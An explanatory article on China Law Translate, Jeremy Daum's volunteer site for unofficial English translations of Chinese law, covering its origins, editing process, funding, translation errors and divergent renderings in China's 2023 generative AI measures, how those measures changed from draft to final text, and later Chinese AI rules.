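# China Law Translate: how Jeremy Daum's free translations of Chinese law are made and used in AI policy research

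## Why the project was founded, who runs it and what pays for it

China Law Translate is a free website that publishes Chinese laws, regulations and policy documents with unofficial English translations. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer at Yale Law School, founded it in 2013 as a place where anyone who knew both languages could translate a sentence or two. It covers subjects from criminal procedure to labour, environmental and internet law. Its translations include China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which makes the site useful to people who study AI policy but do not read Chinese.

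Daum earned his law degree at Washington University in St. Louis in 2005 and has experience in civil rights and employment discrimination litigation, according to re:publica's 2019 conference biography, *Jeremy Daum*. At Yale he is a senior research scholar in law and a senior fellow of the Paul Tsai China Center, which studies Chinese legal reform and US–China relations. The center began in 1999 as the China Law Center. Daum's main field is criminal procedure, especially the protection of juveniles and mentally ill people. The magazine ChinaFile, in a biography last updated in March 2024, also describes him as an authority on China's "social credit system" and co-author of a book on American death penalty law for Chinese readers.

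That biography still places him in Beijing, where he worked for many years, but it seems to be out of date. He was living in Michigan when he recorded the podcast behind The China Project's *How China's laws and social credit system actually work* (2022), and an undated profile in The Wire China describes him as having returned to the United States.

The site was online by 12 February 2013, when *Crowdsourced Chinese legal translation* (2013), a post on the legal translation blog Transblawg, pointed readers to it and described its forum as still "pretty empty". Six months later, From Words to Deeds' *Chinese legal information* (2013) still called the site "fledgling".

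### Laws, ministry rules and drafts

The force of a Chinese legal document depends on which body issued it and whether the text is final. The English word in its title is a poor guide to that force.

A law in the strict sense comes from the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or from its Standing Committee, which legislates between full sessions. Article 10 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), available in English from China Daily, gives these two bodies the state's legislative power. A bill normally goes through three reviews, which typically take six to fourteen months, according to the website NPC Observer. China Justice Observer's *Who Makes the Law in China* (2020) put the number of such laws at more than 200, compared with thousands of lower-ranking texts.

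Those lower-ranking texts include administrative regulations, issued by the State Council (the central government), and departmental rules, issued by its ministries and agencies. A ministry's rule binds the people and companies it covers, but it must stay within the laws that rank above it. The Supreme People's Court also issues judicial interpretations, in which it tells courts how to apply a law. A text's title doesn't always show its rank. Most statutes have "law" in their titles, but NPC Observer notes that a few are called "measures" or "rules", words that ministries also use.

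A draft for comment is a proposed, non-binding text that an authority publishes so the public can respond before it is finalised. The Standing Committee must leave its draft laws open for comment for at least 30 days, unless its leadership decides not to publish them. The Regulatory Review describes a 30-day comment period for most State Council regulations and ministry rules. The final text can differ a good deal from the draft, so anyone who quotes a translated draft as the law may be quoting a duty that never took effect.

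Most of China's binding AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, which often issues them jointly with ministries. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures) are one such joint rule. According to *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a note to clients of their law firm, the CAC and six other bodies published the measures on 13 July 2023, after changing the draft substantially in response to public comments, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

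No English version of these documents has legal force. The legislature and the ministries adopt a Chinese wording, which courts and regulators apply, so a translation is only somebody's reading of it. This holds even for English texts from the Chinese government. Before the project existed, the Law Library of Congress' guide *China* (2012) listed a foreign-investment website run by an agency of China's commerce ministry and noted that the site's translations were for reference only. The project's translations have the same standing. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the project's translation, labels it unofficial and sends readers to the Chinese source for the authoritative text.

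### Why Daum started it

Daum gave his fullest account of why he created the site in an April 2015 interview with the blog China Law & Policy, *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws*. The blog disclosed that it took part in the project as a volunteer translator. Daum's first answer was "Pure selfishness", because he used the translations constantly himself. He then gave three goals.

Daum wanted experts, students and other interested people to be able to contribute without a large commitment. He also wanted software that made translating easier, and a forum where contributors could argue about accuracy and gradually settle on standard English for legal terms that exist only in China. An early notice from the site, which The Living Library reproduced, said contributors could translate as little as they liked, in any order, and the pieces would slowly add up to a complete text. It also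 warned that some translations were still unfinished or clumsy.

Daum illustrated the need for the project with an example from the year he began it. China's revised Criminal Procedure Law had 290 articles. The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation of it with 548 articles, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution office) issued another with 708, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued implementing regulations with 376. Together, these three sets of rules had more than five times as many articles as the law. Someone who translated only the law would have left out most of the detail on how courts, prosecutors and police were to apply it.

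Few people could translate so much alone. "We too often translate the same work," Daum said, adding that people rarely shared the results in any useful way. He did not name the other groups, but one was clearly New York University's U.S. Asia Law Institute, which published English versions of the same three sets of implementing rules in *Translation of China's 2013 Criminal Procedure Law*. It had spent months on them with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, International Bridges to Justice and a group of volunteers. Like Daum, the institute had noticed that translators often covered the statutes but not the implementing rules. It also drew up a glossary to keep its terms consistent, which was close to Daum's third goal. Other people were therefore already pooling their work and sharing it freely, and Daum added a permanent site that any reader could edit.

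Doubts about whether the work is worth doing come up in both of Daum's long interviews. In 2015 the reason for doubt was that more foreign scholars of Chinese law were reading Chinese and more Chinese lawyers were reading English. Daum replied that legal translation requires knowledge of two legal systems as well as two languages, and that Chinese law was becoming more detailed. A summary might once have been enough, but readers now had to parse the text itself and trace it through interpretations and local rules.

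Kaiser Kuo, the host of the 2022 podcast, raised a more basic objection by asking why anyone should study the law of a country that lacks the rule of law. Daum answered that published rules show what the state intends to do. Chinese agencies work from five-year plans, and someone who reads the regulations as they come out can almost match each one to an item in a plan. His hard case was the mass detentions in Xinjiang. In the relevant documents he found no legal basis for locking people up, but he did find regulations against "extremism" that listed suspect behaviour, including abnormally long beards. After critics pointed out the gap, the authorities revised the documents to supply a legal basis, which Daum considered inadequate. The example supports his view that rules show intentions and that law can be used as a standard to hold officials to. It also shows that officials acted well beyond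 the published text, so a translated rule is better evidence of policy than of practice.

### The case against relying on paid services

Daum told China Law & Policy that he was glad whenever a law school, charity or government hired professional translators and shared the result, but that this seldom happened. Translation is expensive, and expert staff usually have to spend more time reviewing it. The few translations that organisations did share were scattered across the internet.

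A handful of subscription services also translated important documents, but Daum complained that their paywalls kept most readers out and that they concentrated on business and transactional law. His project emphasised public law, which governs the state's dealings with its citizens. Its busiest pages in 2015 included the drafts of a domestic violence law and a counter-terrorism law, which he thought other translators were unlikely to take on. He also believed that his site matched the paid services for quality, though he offered no comparison to support this.

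The Interim Measures fit only part of this argument. Mok (2023), *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, is a translation for the subscription service China Law & Practice, which published it on 4 August 2023, three weeks after the rule came out. AI rules matter to companies, so paid translators' commercial focus did not keep this one from being translated. But a reader without a subscription sees little more than the title, the issuing bodies and the dates. The title also shows why Daum wanted a forum for settling terms, since "Tentative Measures for the Administration" and "Interim Measures for the Management" translate the same Chinese words.

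Digital Policy Alert's *China*, another unofficial translation, was also a free alternative. At least three teams therefore translated the same 24 articles into English separately, which is the kind of duplication Daum had set out to end ten years earlier.

### What pays for it

No budget for China Law Translate is publicly known. Readers pay nothing, and contributors work unpaid, though in 2015 the most active could earn points, badges or a T-shirt. Kuo asked Daum in 2022 how he ran the site, and Daum talked about its software and volunteers but mentioned no grant or donor.

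Daum found fewer volunteers than he had hoped. In 2015 only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the panel for editing a translation. In 2022 he said he had not appreciated how few people could do the work, and that the project had never had many consistent translators. People joined for a while, worked on some documents and left. He had not intended the site to become "such a preoccupation of my time". The site's commentary was also a small operation. In *Social credit overview*, a podcast for the site, Daum (2018) apologised for the sound quality, explaining that he was recording on a laptop with a baby asleep in the next room.

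In that recording he said he was from both China Law Translate and the Paul Tsai China Center. His Yale job is the only visible source of paid time for the project, and it probably explains how he has kept the site going for so long. It is not publicly known how much of his working week he spends on the site or who pays for the hosting.

Susan Finder, who writes a comparable free site on China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court Monitor, had no such post and taught part-time. In *Do you need the Supreme People's Court Monitor*, Finder (2016) told readers that her teaching and scholarship did not pay nearly enough to cover university tuition for even one child. She asked them to find foundation money, donate through a law school at Peking University or hire her as a consultant.

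The Center's funding is much better documented. Paul Gewirtz, a Yale professor of constitutional law, founded the Center in 1999, according to his profile in the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Gewirtz*. He told the Yale Daily News in 2016 that alumni gifts, various grants and the Law School had supported it. The Hewlett Foundation's *Yale University* (2007) lists one of those grants, $10 million for the Center's general support, awarded in February 2007 for 60 months. The grant ended in early 2012, about a year before Daum's site appeared, so it doesn't show who funded the translations.

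The Center's present name comes from a $30 million gift that Yale Law School announced in March 2016. The donor, Joseph Tsai, a Yale graduate who was then executive vice chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, gave it in honour of his father, Paul Tsai, the first student from Taiwan to earn the Law School's research doctorate. Gewirtz said the money would give the Center "solid footing" and continuing support. Since Daum works there, some of it may indirectly support the time he spends on translation, but neither Tsai nor Yale said the gift was for China Law Translate. Users of the translations may want to know that Alibaba also offers AI services that fall under the CAC's rules, though no public evidence links the gift to the choice or wording of any translation.

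## How a Chinese text is translated, checked and corrected

A document on China Law Translate starts as a page of Chinese, which the site's software divides into single-sentence translation units. A reader who switches on the translation mode can click on any unit, compare the Chinese with the English and type a new version. When Daum explained this process to China Law & Policy in 2015, he said every visitor would see a change once the person making it had approved it. He did not mention an editor reviewing it first.

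Sentences that nobody has translated stay in Chinese, so a page can be useful long before it is complete. Daum suggested that anyone who found the provision they were looking for still in Chinese should translate it and leave it there for the next person. Colleagues often told him they would contribute if they had time, but lack of time was the problem he had built the site to get around.

The site records every change to every unit, so a vandal's edits are easy to reverse. When the site launched, Transblawg noted that it ran on Transposh, an add-on for the blogging software WordPress, so Daum did not have to build these features himself. The developer's notes describe Transposh as a general tool for blogs that combines machine translation with corrections readers make on the page, and that has a history log for deleting bad translations. Working sentence by sentence makes small contributions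 easy, but it suits legal texts less well because a legal term should have the same translation throughout a document, and someone who edits one sentence may never look at the others.

Contributors who logged in got credit for their work in each unit's history, but in 2015 most preferred to stay anonymous and didn't log in. Daum was willing to post complete translations from outside with the donor's name or logo. He wanted every page to remain editable, so he planned to keep a PDF of the text as submitted so that nobody could blame the donor for other people's later changes. He was also asking organisations to let him repost translations they had made for a single meeting or court case and never used again.

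Readers who disagreed with a translation but did not want to overwrite it could leave a comment. They could also use a tool called Factlink to add margin notes to a particular passage. Daum expected plenty of argument over terminology in these notes, since even native speakers disagree about what their own legal terms mean.

### What has changed since 2015

The basic method was still in use in early 2022, when Daum described it again to The China Project. In translation mode, a dot appeared after every sentence, and clicking it opened a box with the original text and a space for the translation. But contributors now had to create an account because, Daum said, "I do like to know who did the translations." The requirement ended the anonymity most contributors had chosen seven years earlier. It makes them easier to hold to account, but a reader who spots a typo has to register before fixing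 it.

Daum did not mention Factlink or the donated PDFs in 2022, and it is unclear whether either still exists. It is also unclear whether the site still runs on Transposh, whose developer's notes list no release after September 2022.

The site has stayed active. The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) described Daum as a contributing editor. Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures* copied the site's page on the Interim Measures on 20 March 2026. The page's header gives the date of the rule, the issuing bodies and a link to the Chinese text on the CAC's website. The byline is "China Law Translate" and names no individual translator. The copy shows that the page was still online, but not whether readers could still edit it.

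### How collaborative the work is

Descriptions of the site tend to emphasise crowd-sourcing, which fairly describes its software but is a less reliable guide to who writes the English. ChinaFile writes that the site "crowd-sources unofficial English translations", and The China Project's *Why the law matters in China* calls it a "Wiki-style resource".

Of the 1% or so of visitors who had opened the translation panel by 2015, some must have left without changing anything, so the share who had contributed was probably smaller. Daum gave no total number of visitors, so the number of translators can't be calculated from the percentage. One percent of a very large readership could still be a decent team, but the shortage of regular translators he described in 2022 makes this unlikely. The site is "collaborative" in the sense that it lets several people work on a translation. That may have happened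 for some documents, but readers can't assume that several people have checked any given page.

How much of the work Daum does himself is not publicly known. The edit histories could give a partial answer, though the anonymous contributions of the early years would leave gaps. His own comments suggest that he does a large share. He told China Law & Policy that he generally found at least one typo to correct when he read through a translation, and that he had fixed some obvious mistakes more than once. The page on the Interim Measures is dated 13 July 2023, the day the CAC published the rule. If the English went up that day, one practised translator or a very small group probably wrote it, since visitors contributing occasional sentences would be unlikely to complete 24 articles so quickly.

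Daum was more surprised by another figure from 2015. About 20% of the site's traffic came from people in China, with their computers set to Chinese, who were reading Chinese law in Chinese. He guessed that they came because his site put the whole text of a law on one page, while other sites often spread it over several, which made it hard to search. He had not planned for this use, and these visitors came even though the site loaded slowly behind China's internet firewall. They may have been well placed to check the translations if they could read English, but they had no particular reason to look at them.

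### Whether readers catch the mistakes

When China Law & Policy asked Daum how he guaranteed accuracy, he replied, "Oh, hah, I don't." He said the contributors did their best and that, on his site at least, any reader could correct the mistakes they saw.

This is a reasonable answer for a free service, and few paid translations let readers change the text. But it depends on readers noticing mistakes and fixing them, and the 1% figure suggests that very few fixed any. Readers can spot a missing word from the English alone, but to spot a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning they have to compare it with the Chinese, which the people who most need a translation can't do.

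Article 1 of the project's version of the Interim Measures gives the rule's purpose as "so as promote" the healthy development of generative AI, with the "to" missing. The typo is in the opening sentence of one of the best-known Chinese AI rules, and readers don't need Chinese to correct it. It was still there in Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026, two years and eight months after the page's date. Readers may have ignored it because it misleads nobody, and there is no count of the errors they did fix. Still, the typo shows that an obvious mistake can last for years, so less visible ones can too.

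The full copy in AGORA contains more serious errors, although the site may have corrected them since. They show up on comparison with the Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023):

- **Article 4** lists content that services must not generate, such as incitement to subversion. The English has the list but no verb to go with it, because the translator left out 不得生成 ("must not generate"). Most readers will guess that the list is a prohibition.
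- **Article 8** sets rules for 数据标注, "data annotation", which means labelling the examples that developers use to train a model. The project has "manual tagging". The April 2023 draft did refer to human annotation (人工标注), so the project's wording is probably left over from the draft. It makes the article look narrower than it is, as if labelling by software fell outside it.
- **Article 19** requires companies to explain certain things about their training data to inspectors, including its 规模, or scale. The project has "models", perhaps because the Chinese word for "model", 模型, shares a character with the word for "scale".

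The error in Article 19 matters most for AI policy. Someone who relied on the translation would not learn that Chinese regulators can ask a company how much data it trained on. The English sentence reads smoothly, so a reader who doesn't know Chinese has no reason to doubt it.

Digital Policy Alert's translation correctly has "scale" in Article 19 and "data annotation" in Article 8, but it leaves out the second paragraphs of Articles 11 and 14. The paragraph in Article 11 requires companies to deal promptly with people's requests to see, correct or delete their personal information. The one in Article 14 requires them to take action, such as suspension, against users who break the law with their services, and to report those users to the authorities. The project's version includes both paragraphs, so on this evidence it is more complete but less accurate in some details, and a careful reader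 would want to look at both translations.

### "Regulated use" and "tolerant and cautious"

Some translations differ because the Chinese allows more than one reading, not because one of them is wrong. Two phrases near the start of the Interim Measures show how far the English versions can diverge. The comparison below includes a third translation, LexisNexis China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

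| Chinese | China Law Translate | Digital Policy Alert | LexisNexis China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 规范应用 (Article 1) | regulated use | standardised application | regulated application |
| 包容审慎 (Article 3) | tolerant and cautious | inclusive and prudent | inclusion, prudence |
| 监管 (Article 3) | management | supervision | regulation |

The difficult word in Article 1 is 规范 (*guifan*). It can be a noun meaning a norm or specification, a verb meaning to regulate something or bring it into line with rules, or an adjective for something that already follows them. The Fushun city government's copy of *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, official answers to reporters' questions about the measures, uses it first as a noun, for the basic norms that apply to AI services, and then as a verb, for regulating how companies handle data. The project also varies its translation, using "regulated" in Article 1, "standardized"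 in Article 8 and "Specifications" in the title of Chapter III.

A reader would take "regulated use" to mean that the government wants people to use generative AI under rules, but might take "standardised application" to refer to technical standards or to an effort to make every company's product work in the same way. The Chinese phrase is closer to use that is orderly and follows the rules, so the project's wording, "regulated use", is safer. "Standardised application" is still a respectable choice. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) used "standardized application" in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, their translation of the April draft, even though they had consulted the project's version while editing. No company's duties depend on the choice, because Article 1 only states the purpose of the measures.

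The phrase in Article 3 combines 包容 (*baorong*) and 审慎 (*shenshen*). *Baorong* can mean to include, but also to tolerate or make allowances for. *Shenshen* means careful, cautious or prudent. Chinese governments have used this set phrase since 2017 for regulating new kinds of business. The legal scholar Liu explains in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* (2022) that it requires officials to give a new industry time to develop and room to make mistakes, and then to intervene at the right moment and in proportion to the risk to the public. Some local authorities give new businesses an observation period of one or two years. Many also waive or reduce penalties for minor violations.

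Liu insists that this is not another name for weak regulation. He uses online lending between individuals as an example of what can go wrong. Regulators were lenient after the first Chinese platform opened in 2007, the industry grew wildly, and in 2018 a wave of platforms collapsed, with heavy losses for investors. He concludes that regulators had been too tolerant and not cautious enough.

The project's "tolerant" therefore conveys the meaning better than "inclusive". In English, "inclusive" regulation suggests wide participation or fair access, neither of which is meant, and a reader could miss that the phrase contains a promise of some leniency for companies. "Cautious" is riskier because it could suggest that officials are wary of AI and inclined to hold it back. Liu's caution applies to the regulators as well, who must avoid stepping in too early or too hard, and "prudent" conveys this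 somewhat better.

"Inclusive and prudent" is easier to recognise. Liu's own English abstract uses "inclusive and prudential regulation", and readers who know the policy from other documents may not realise that "tolerant and cautious" refers to the same policy. But even the Chinese government has not settled on one English version. *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017), an article on the State Council's English website, uses both "inclusive and cautious" and "inclusiveness and prudence". It also reports the premier's warning that officials should not simply leave the market alone.

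The project's "management" for 监管 (*jianguan*) is harder to defend. The word means regulation or supervision, and the title of the measures uses a different word, 管理, for "management". Article 3 calls for 监管 that varies with the type and grade of service, and Article 16 uses the same Chinese phrase when it requires the authorities to write detailed rules for it. The project translates the phrase as "graded management by category" in Article 3 and "regulation by type and grade" in Article 16, so a reader of the English could easily miss that Article 16 provides for putting Article 3 into practice.

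## From draft to final rule: the generative AI measures of 2023

China Law Translate covered both the draft and the final text of the generative AI rules, so its readers can see what the regulator changed. The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved a revised text on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, according to *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng's comparison of the two versions on the Future of Privacy Forum's blog. The final text came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. Six other bodies issued it jointly with the CAC, and getting their agreement may explain much of the wait after 23 May.

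Commentators disagree about the publication date. Sun and Zeng give 10 July, while Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*, give 13 July. The header of the project's page, which Longterm Wiki copied, accounts for both dates. It lists 10 July as the promulgation date, the date the authorities put on the measures, and links to a page on the CAC's website whose address contains the date 13 July. The project's own page is also dated 13 July.

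### What the project published around the text

Daum translated the draft in April and wrote an overview of it. He discussed both in The China Project's *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, an episode of Kaiser Kuo's Sinica podcast. It was recorded late that month, while the CAC was still taking comments. When Kuo asked, Daum said he had not used ChatGPT for the translation.

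The overview sorted the draft's requirements under five headings: censorship and content controls, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation, and privacy and data protection. Daum thought that censorship took a distinctive form in China but that other governments were also trying to address the other four issues. Someone who had read only about the draft's "core socialist values" could easily have missed this overlap.

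When the final text appeared in July, the project added a chart comparing the final rules with the draft and a note on the main changes. Both are separate pages linked from the top of the translation.

The header names only the first three issuing bodies, in Chinese, followed by "etc." AGORA's copy of the translation lists all seven in English at the end. They are the CAC, the national planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security. The CAC had issued the draft alone. Sun and Zeng conclude that it became less prominent in the final version, with other ministries taking on the promotion of AI.

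### Article 2: who has to follow the rules

In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and to services for the public. On that reading, a university laboratory would have had to follow the rules even while testing a model that no outsider could use.

The final Article 2, in the project's translation, covers only the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. A new paragraph exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The Interim Measures, including their rules on training data, therefore do not apply to a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house.

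The change is probably smaller than it looks in English. The draft's Chinese wording was 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品，面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的, which reads most naturally as a single condition covering those who develop or use generative AI products *to provide services* to the public. Huang and colleagues split it in two by adding "and". On the more natural reading, the draft already excluded purely internal research, and the final text made this explicit.

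The draft still left it unclear who counted as the public. Sun and Zeng had asked whether the rules would cover a service licensed to one private company for its staff. They consider the new paragraph a partial answer, and cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported internal use and supply between exempt organisations. But they point out that China's rules on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms are not limited to services offered to the public, so an in-house tool exempt from these measures may still fall under those rules.

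The final measures added Article 20, under which the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that break the rules. It is less clear that Article 2 widened the rules. Sun and Zeng argue that the final version extends them to foreign services that people in China can use, but the draft already covered services to the public in China and did not exempt foreign providers.

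### Training data: from a guarantee to an effort

Article 7 of the draft required providers to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The final version requires them to "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data", including its truth and accuracy. Sun and Zeng describe this as a shift from a duty about outcomes to one about conduct. Under the draft, a provider whose training data contained falsehoods could have been in breach however carefully it had filtered the data. An inspector applying the final rule would have to look at what the provider had done to improve the data.

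Kendra Schaefer, a technology specialist at the consultancy Trivium and the podcast's other guest, had explained that the draft's version could not work for large models because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, much of it inaccurate or biased. Daum agreed that the standard was unworkable and doubted that anyone could say what it meant. His overview gave the example of a famous artist's picture of a unicorn. The picture is false, since unicorns don't exist, but a dataset can still contain an accurate copy of it.

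The CAC made a similar change to the rule on generated content. The draft said that such content "shall be true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. The final Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability.

The final measures did less to resolve Daum's objection to the copyright rule. The draft barred training data that contained "content infringing intellectual property rights". He called this circular because it was unsettled whether training a model on a copyrighted work infringes the owner's rights. He thought the answer might depend on what the model produced and whether it competed with the original. The final text bars providers from infringing other people's intellectual property rights when they train a model. This shifts the focus from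 the data's contents to the provider's conduct, but still leaves unclear whether a developer can lawfully copy a novel into a training set.

Daum also asked whether developers would need consent for every piece of personal information, such as a stranger's face in the background of a street photograph. Both the draft and the final rule allow legal grounds other than consent, so his concern was how broadly those grounds would apply. Article 7 also became stricter in one respect, by requiring providers to use foundational models from lawful sources as well as lawful data. This matters to companies that build their services on someone else's model.

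### Other duties that changed

The table compares five more provisions, using Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft and the project's translation of the final text.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' identities | Providers must require real identity information (Article 9) | No such provision |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from their input and usage (Article 11) | No ban on profiling, but no collection of unnecessary personal information (Article 11) |
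| Illegal output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Article 15) | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities (Article 14) |
| Security assessment | Required before offering services to the public (Article 6) | Required for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where other laws set no penalty (Article 20) | No separate fine (Article 21) |

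Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* also lists the real-name rule, the profiling ban and the three-month deadline for retraining among the requirements that the CAC removed. But the final measures require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not.

A duty dropped from the measures may also remain in other laws. The draft's real-name rule referred to the Cybersecurity Law, which the CAC had no power to repeal. Sun and Zeng write that the final text removed all references to fines, but under Article 21 violators still face penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. The CAC removed only the additional fine for cases those laws do not cover.

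The two versions are easy to confuse. Longterm Wiki's summary of the project's page on the final text lists requirements that users verify their real names and that providers complete security assessments before public launch. The real-name requirement was in Article 9 of the draft but is not in the final measures. The security assessment requirement resembles the draft's Article 6 more closely than the final Article 17, which applies only to certain services. A copy of the project's page, including its link to the comparison chart, appears directly below the summary.

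### How Daum and Schaefer read the draft

When asked how the draft differed from the deep synthesis rules, which had taken effect only that January, Daum replied, "I don't think there is much of a difference". Both sets of rules covered computer-generated text, images, audio and video, and he was surprised that an update had come so soon.

Schaefer agreed that ChatGPT "clearly" fitted under the earlier rules, but she was more interested in why the CAC had written new ones. Officials had written the deep synthesis rules with deepfakes in mind, before they were thinking about generative AI. ChatGPT then raised questions about training data that those rules did not address. The final measures support both points. Article 12 requires providers to label images and video according to the deep synthesis rules, while Article 7 adds separate duties for training data.

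Daum said Chinese officials could move quickly because "they're willing to walk some of it back". Schaefer added that in a one-party system they could revise a rule without a long political fight, and compared them to start-ups that "fail fast and often". She expected companies to complain that the draft would cripple them against foreign competitors, and said comparing a draft with the final text often showed what people had complained about.

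They soon proved largely right, as the CAC dropped or softened several of the draft's most demanding duties before the rules took effect. Sun and Zeng attribute many of the changes to feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from legal experts and research institutes. They infer this partly from public statements about the draft, which make it plausible that lobbying worked but do not show which company secured which change.

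Daum and Schaefer disagreed more about what would happen to the industry. Schaefer thought strict data rules could push companies towards narrow business uses, such as a carmaker training a model on its own customer data, though she said this depended on the final version. Daum expected AI-generated content to keep spreading on Chinese social media because people wanted it and because, he argued, the authorities tended to enforce speech rules when content caused a disturbance rather than against every forbidden sentence. He still expected the threat of enforcement to make people more careful. Sun and Zeng report that by 4 September 2023, eleven companies had completed their algorithm filings and received approval to offer generative AI services to the public. The data rule that worried Schaefer had been softened by then, so these approvals are weak evidence of whether she was right about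 the draft.

Daum's most important legal point was that the people who create the tools "will be liable as the content producers". The final text kept this liability in Article 9, which makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". Sun and Zeng trace that term to CAC rules from 2019, whereas the draft had used a new and undefined one. They still find the scope of the liability unclear, since users prompt the chatbot to produce the content.

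Both versions hold responsible whoever uses generative AI to provide a service, including by selling access through a programming interface, so "people who create the tools" is slightly too broad. A start-up that builds a public chatbot on another company's model is liable, while a laboratory that creates a model but offers no service is not.

Daum also warned against reading too much into the draft. He called it "a band aid", a quick response to a new problem, and contrasted it with long-term plans for shared computing power and a national data market. He said foreign governments and journalists tended to give every new Chinese document the same weight and to seize on the latest one.

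### AI rules from 2025 and 2026

The project later translated China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC released them on 14 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), and they took effect on 1 September. The project's English text is available in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

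These rules deal with problems that Daum and Schaefer had raised two years earlier. On the podcast, Daum distinguished a visible label, which tells viewers that a machine made something, from a technical mark, which lets officials trace it to the tool that made it. The 2025 measures define these as "explicit" and "implicit" labels. Schaefer had doubted that labels would survive copying and pasting. Article 4 now requires an explicit label in files that users download or export. Under Article 6, platforms must check a file's metadata and warn viewers about suspected AI content even when the metadata contains no label. Plain text pasted from a chatbot could still appear without a warning if the platform detects no other trace of AI.

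Daum had also wondered whether he would be liable for passing on a post whose label someone else had removed. Article 10 forbids people to "maliciously" delete or conceal labels, which suggests that an unwitting reposter would not break that rule. But the article also requires users to declare AI-generated content they publish, and it makes no express exception for people who don't know that a machine made it.

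The translation calls the Interim Measures the "Measures on the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", but in 2023 the project called them "Interim Measures for the Management" of those services. A reader who searches for the earlier title could miss the connection between the two rules.

The next major rule concerned human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, and *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, from the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, referred readers to the project's English version. Because the CAC had softened its demands on training data in the 2023 rules, Ding predicted that it would also weaken a new requirement that such data reflect "core socialist values". He also expected companies to resist a provision that would bar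 them from training models on users' conversations without separate consent.

Comments closed on 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. The CAC and four other bodies adopted the final measures on 10 April, 104 days after the draft, about the same pace as in 2023. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of users who lost access to their chatbots, notes that the measures took effect on 15 July and prohibit virtual intimate relationships for minors but not for adults. It also notes that Article 24 requires providers that identify a major safety risk to take measures such as restricting functions or stopping the service, and to preserve records.

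It is unclear whether the project has translated the CAC's draft on digital avatars, or "digital virtual humans". The CAC published the draft on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) reported that the draft would require prominent labels on the avatars and ban services that mislead children or encourage addiction.

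Daum's own comments on these newer rules are harder to find than the translations. In a 2025 interview with Evan Peng for The Wire China, available only to subscribers, he compared American and Chinese approaches to AI regulation and discussed data privacy and the future of TikTok. He was not among the six contributors to ChinaFile's discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, published on 12 June 2026. The contributors included Graham Webster, who had edited Huang and colleagues' translation of the 2023 draft.

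## Who relies on the translations, and where they fall short

Legal scholars, think tanks and archives use China Law Translate's English versions of Chinese AI rules, and some of their arguments depend on the exact wording of the translations. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards, company policies and other documents for rules on halting AI systems and found binding requirements in only seven. The two Chinese documents among the seven are the Interim Measures and the April 2026 measures on human-like AI services, and he quotes the project's translation of both.

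He took two provisions from the Interim Measures. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, which he classes as halting a flow of information. Article 21 lets regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. He left out the second paragraph of Article 14, on suspending users who break the law, because the service keeps running for everyone else.

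The project's English follows the Chinese closely in the passages Perez quotes from these two articles. Article 24 of the 2026 measures requires providers that discover major security threats to take steps such as "stopping the provision of services to users". Perez counts this as stopping the service itself, because the trigger is a threat in the service and not a user's conduct. But the English could also mean cutting off only some users, so anyone who relies on this point should check the Chinese text, which he links to.

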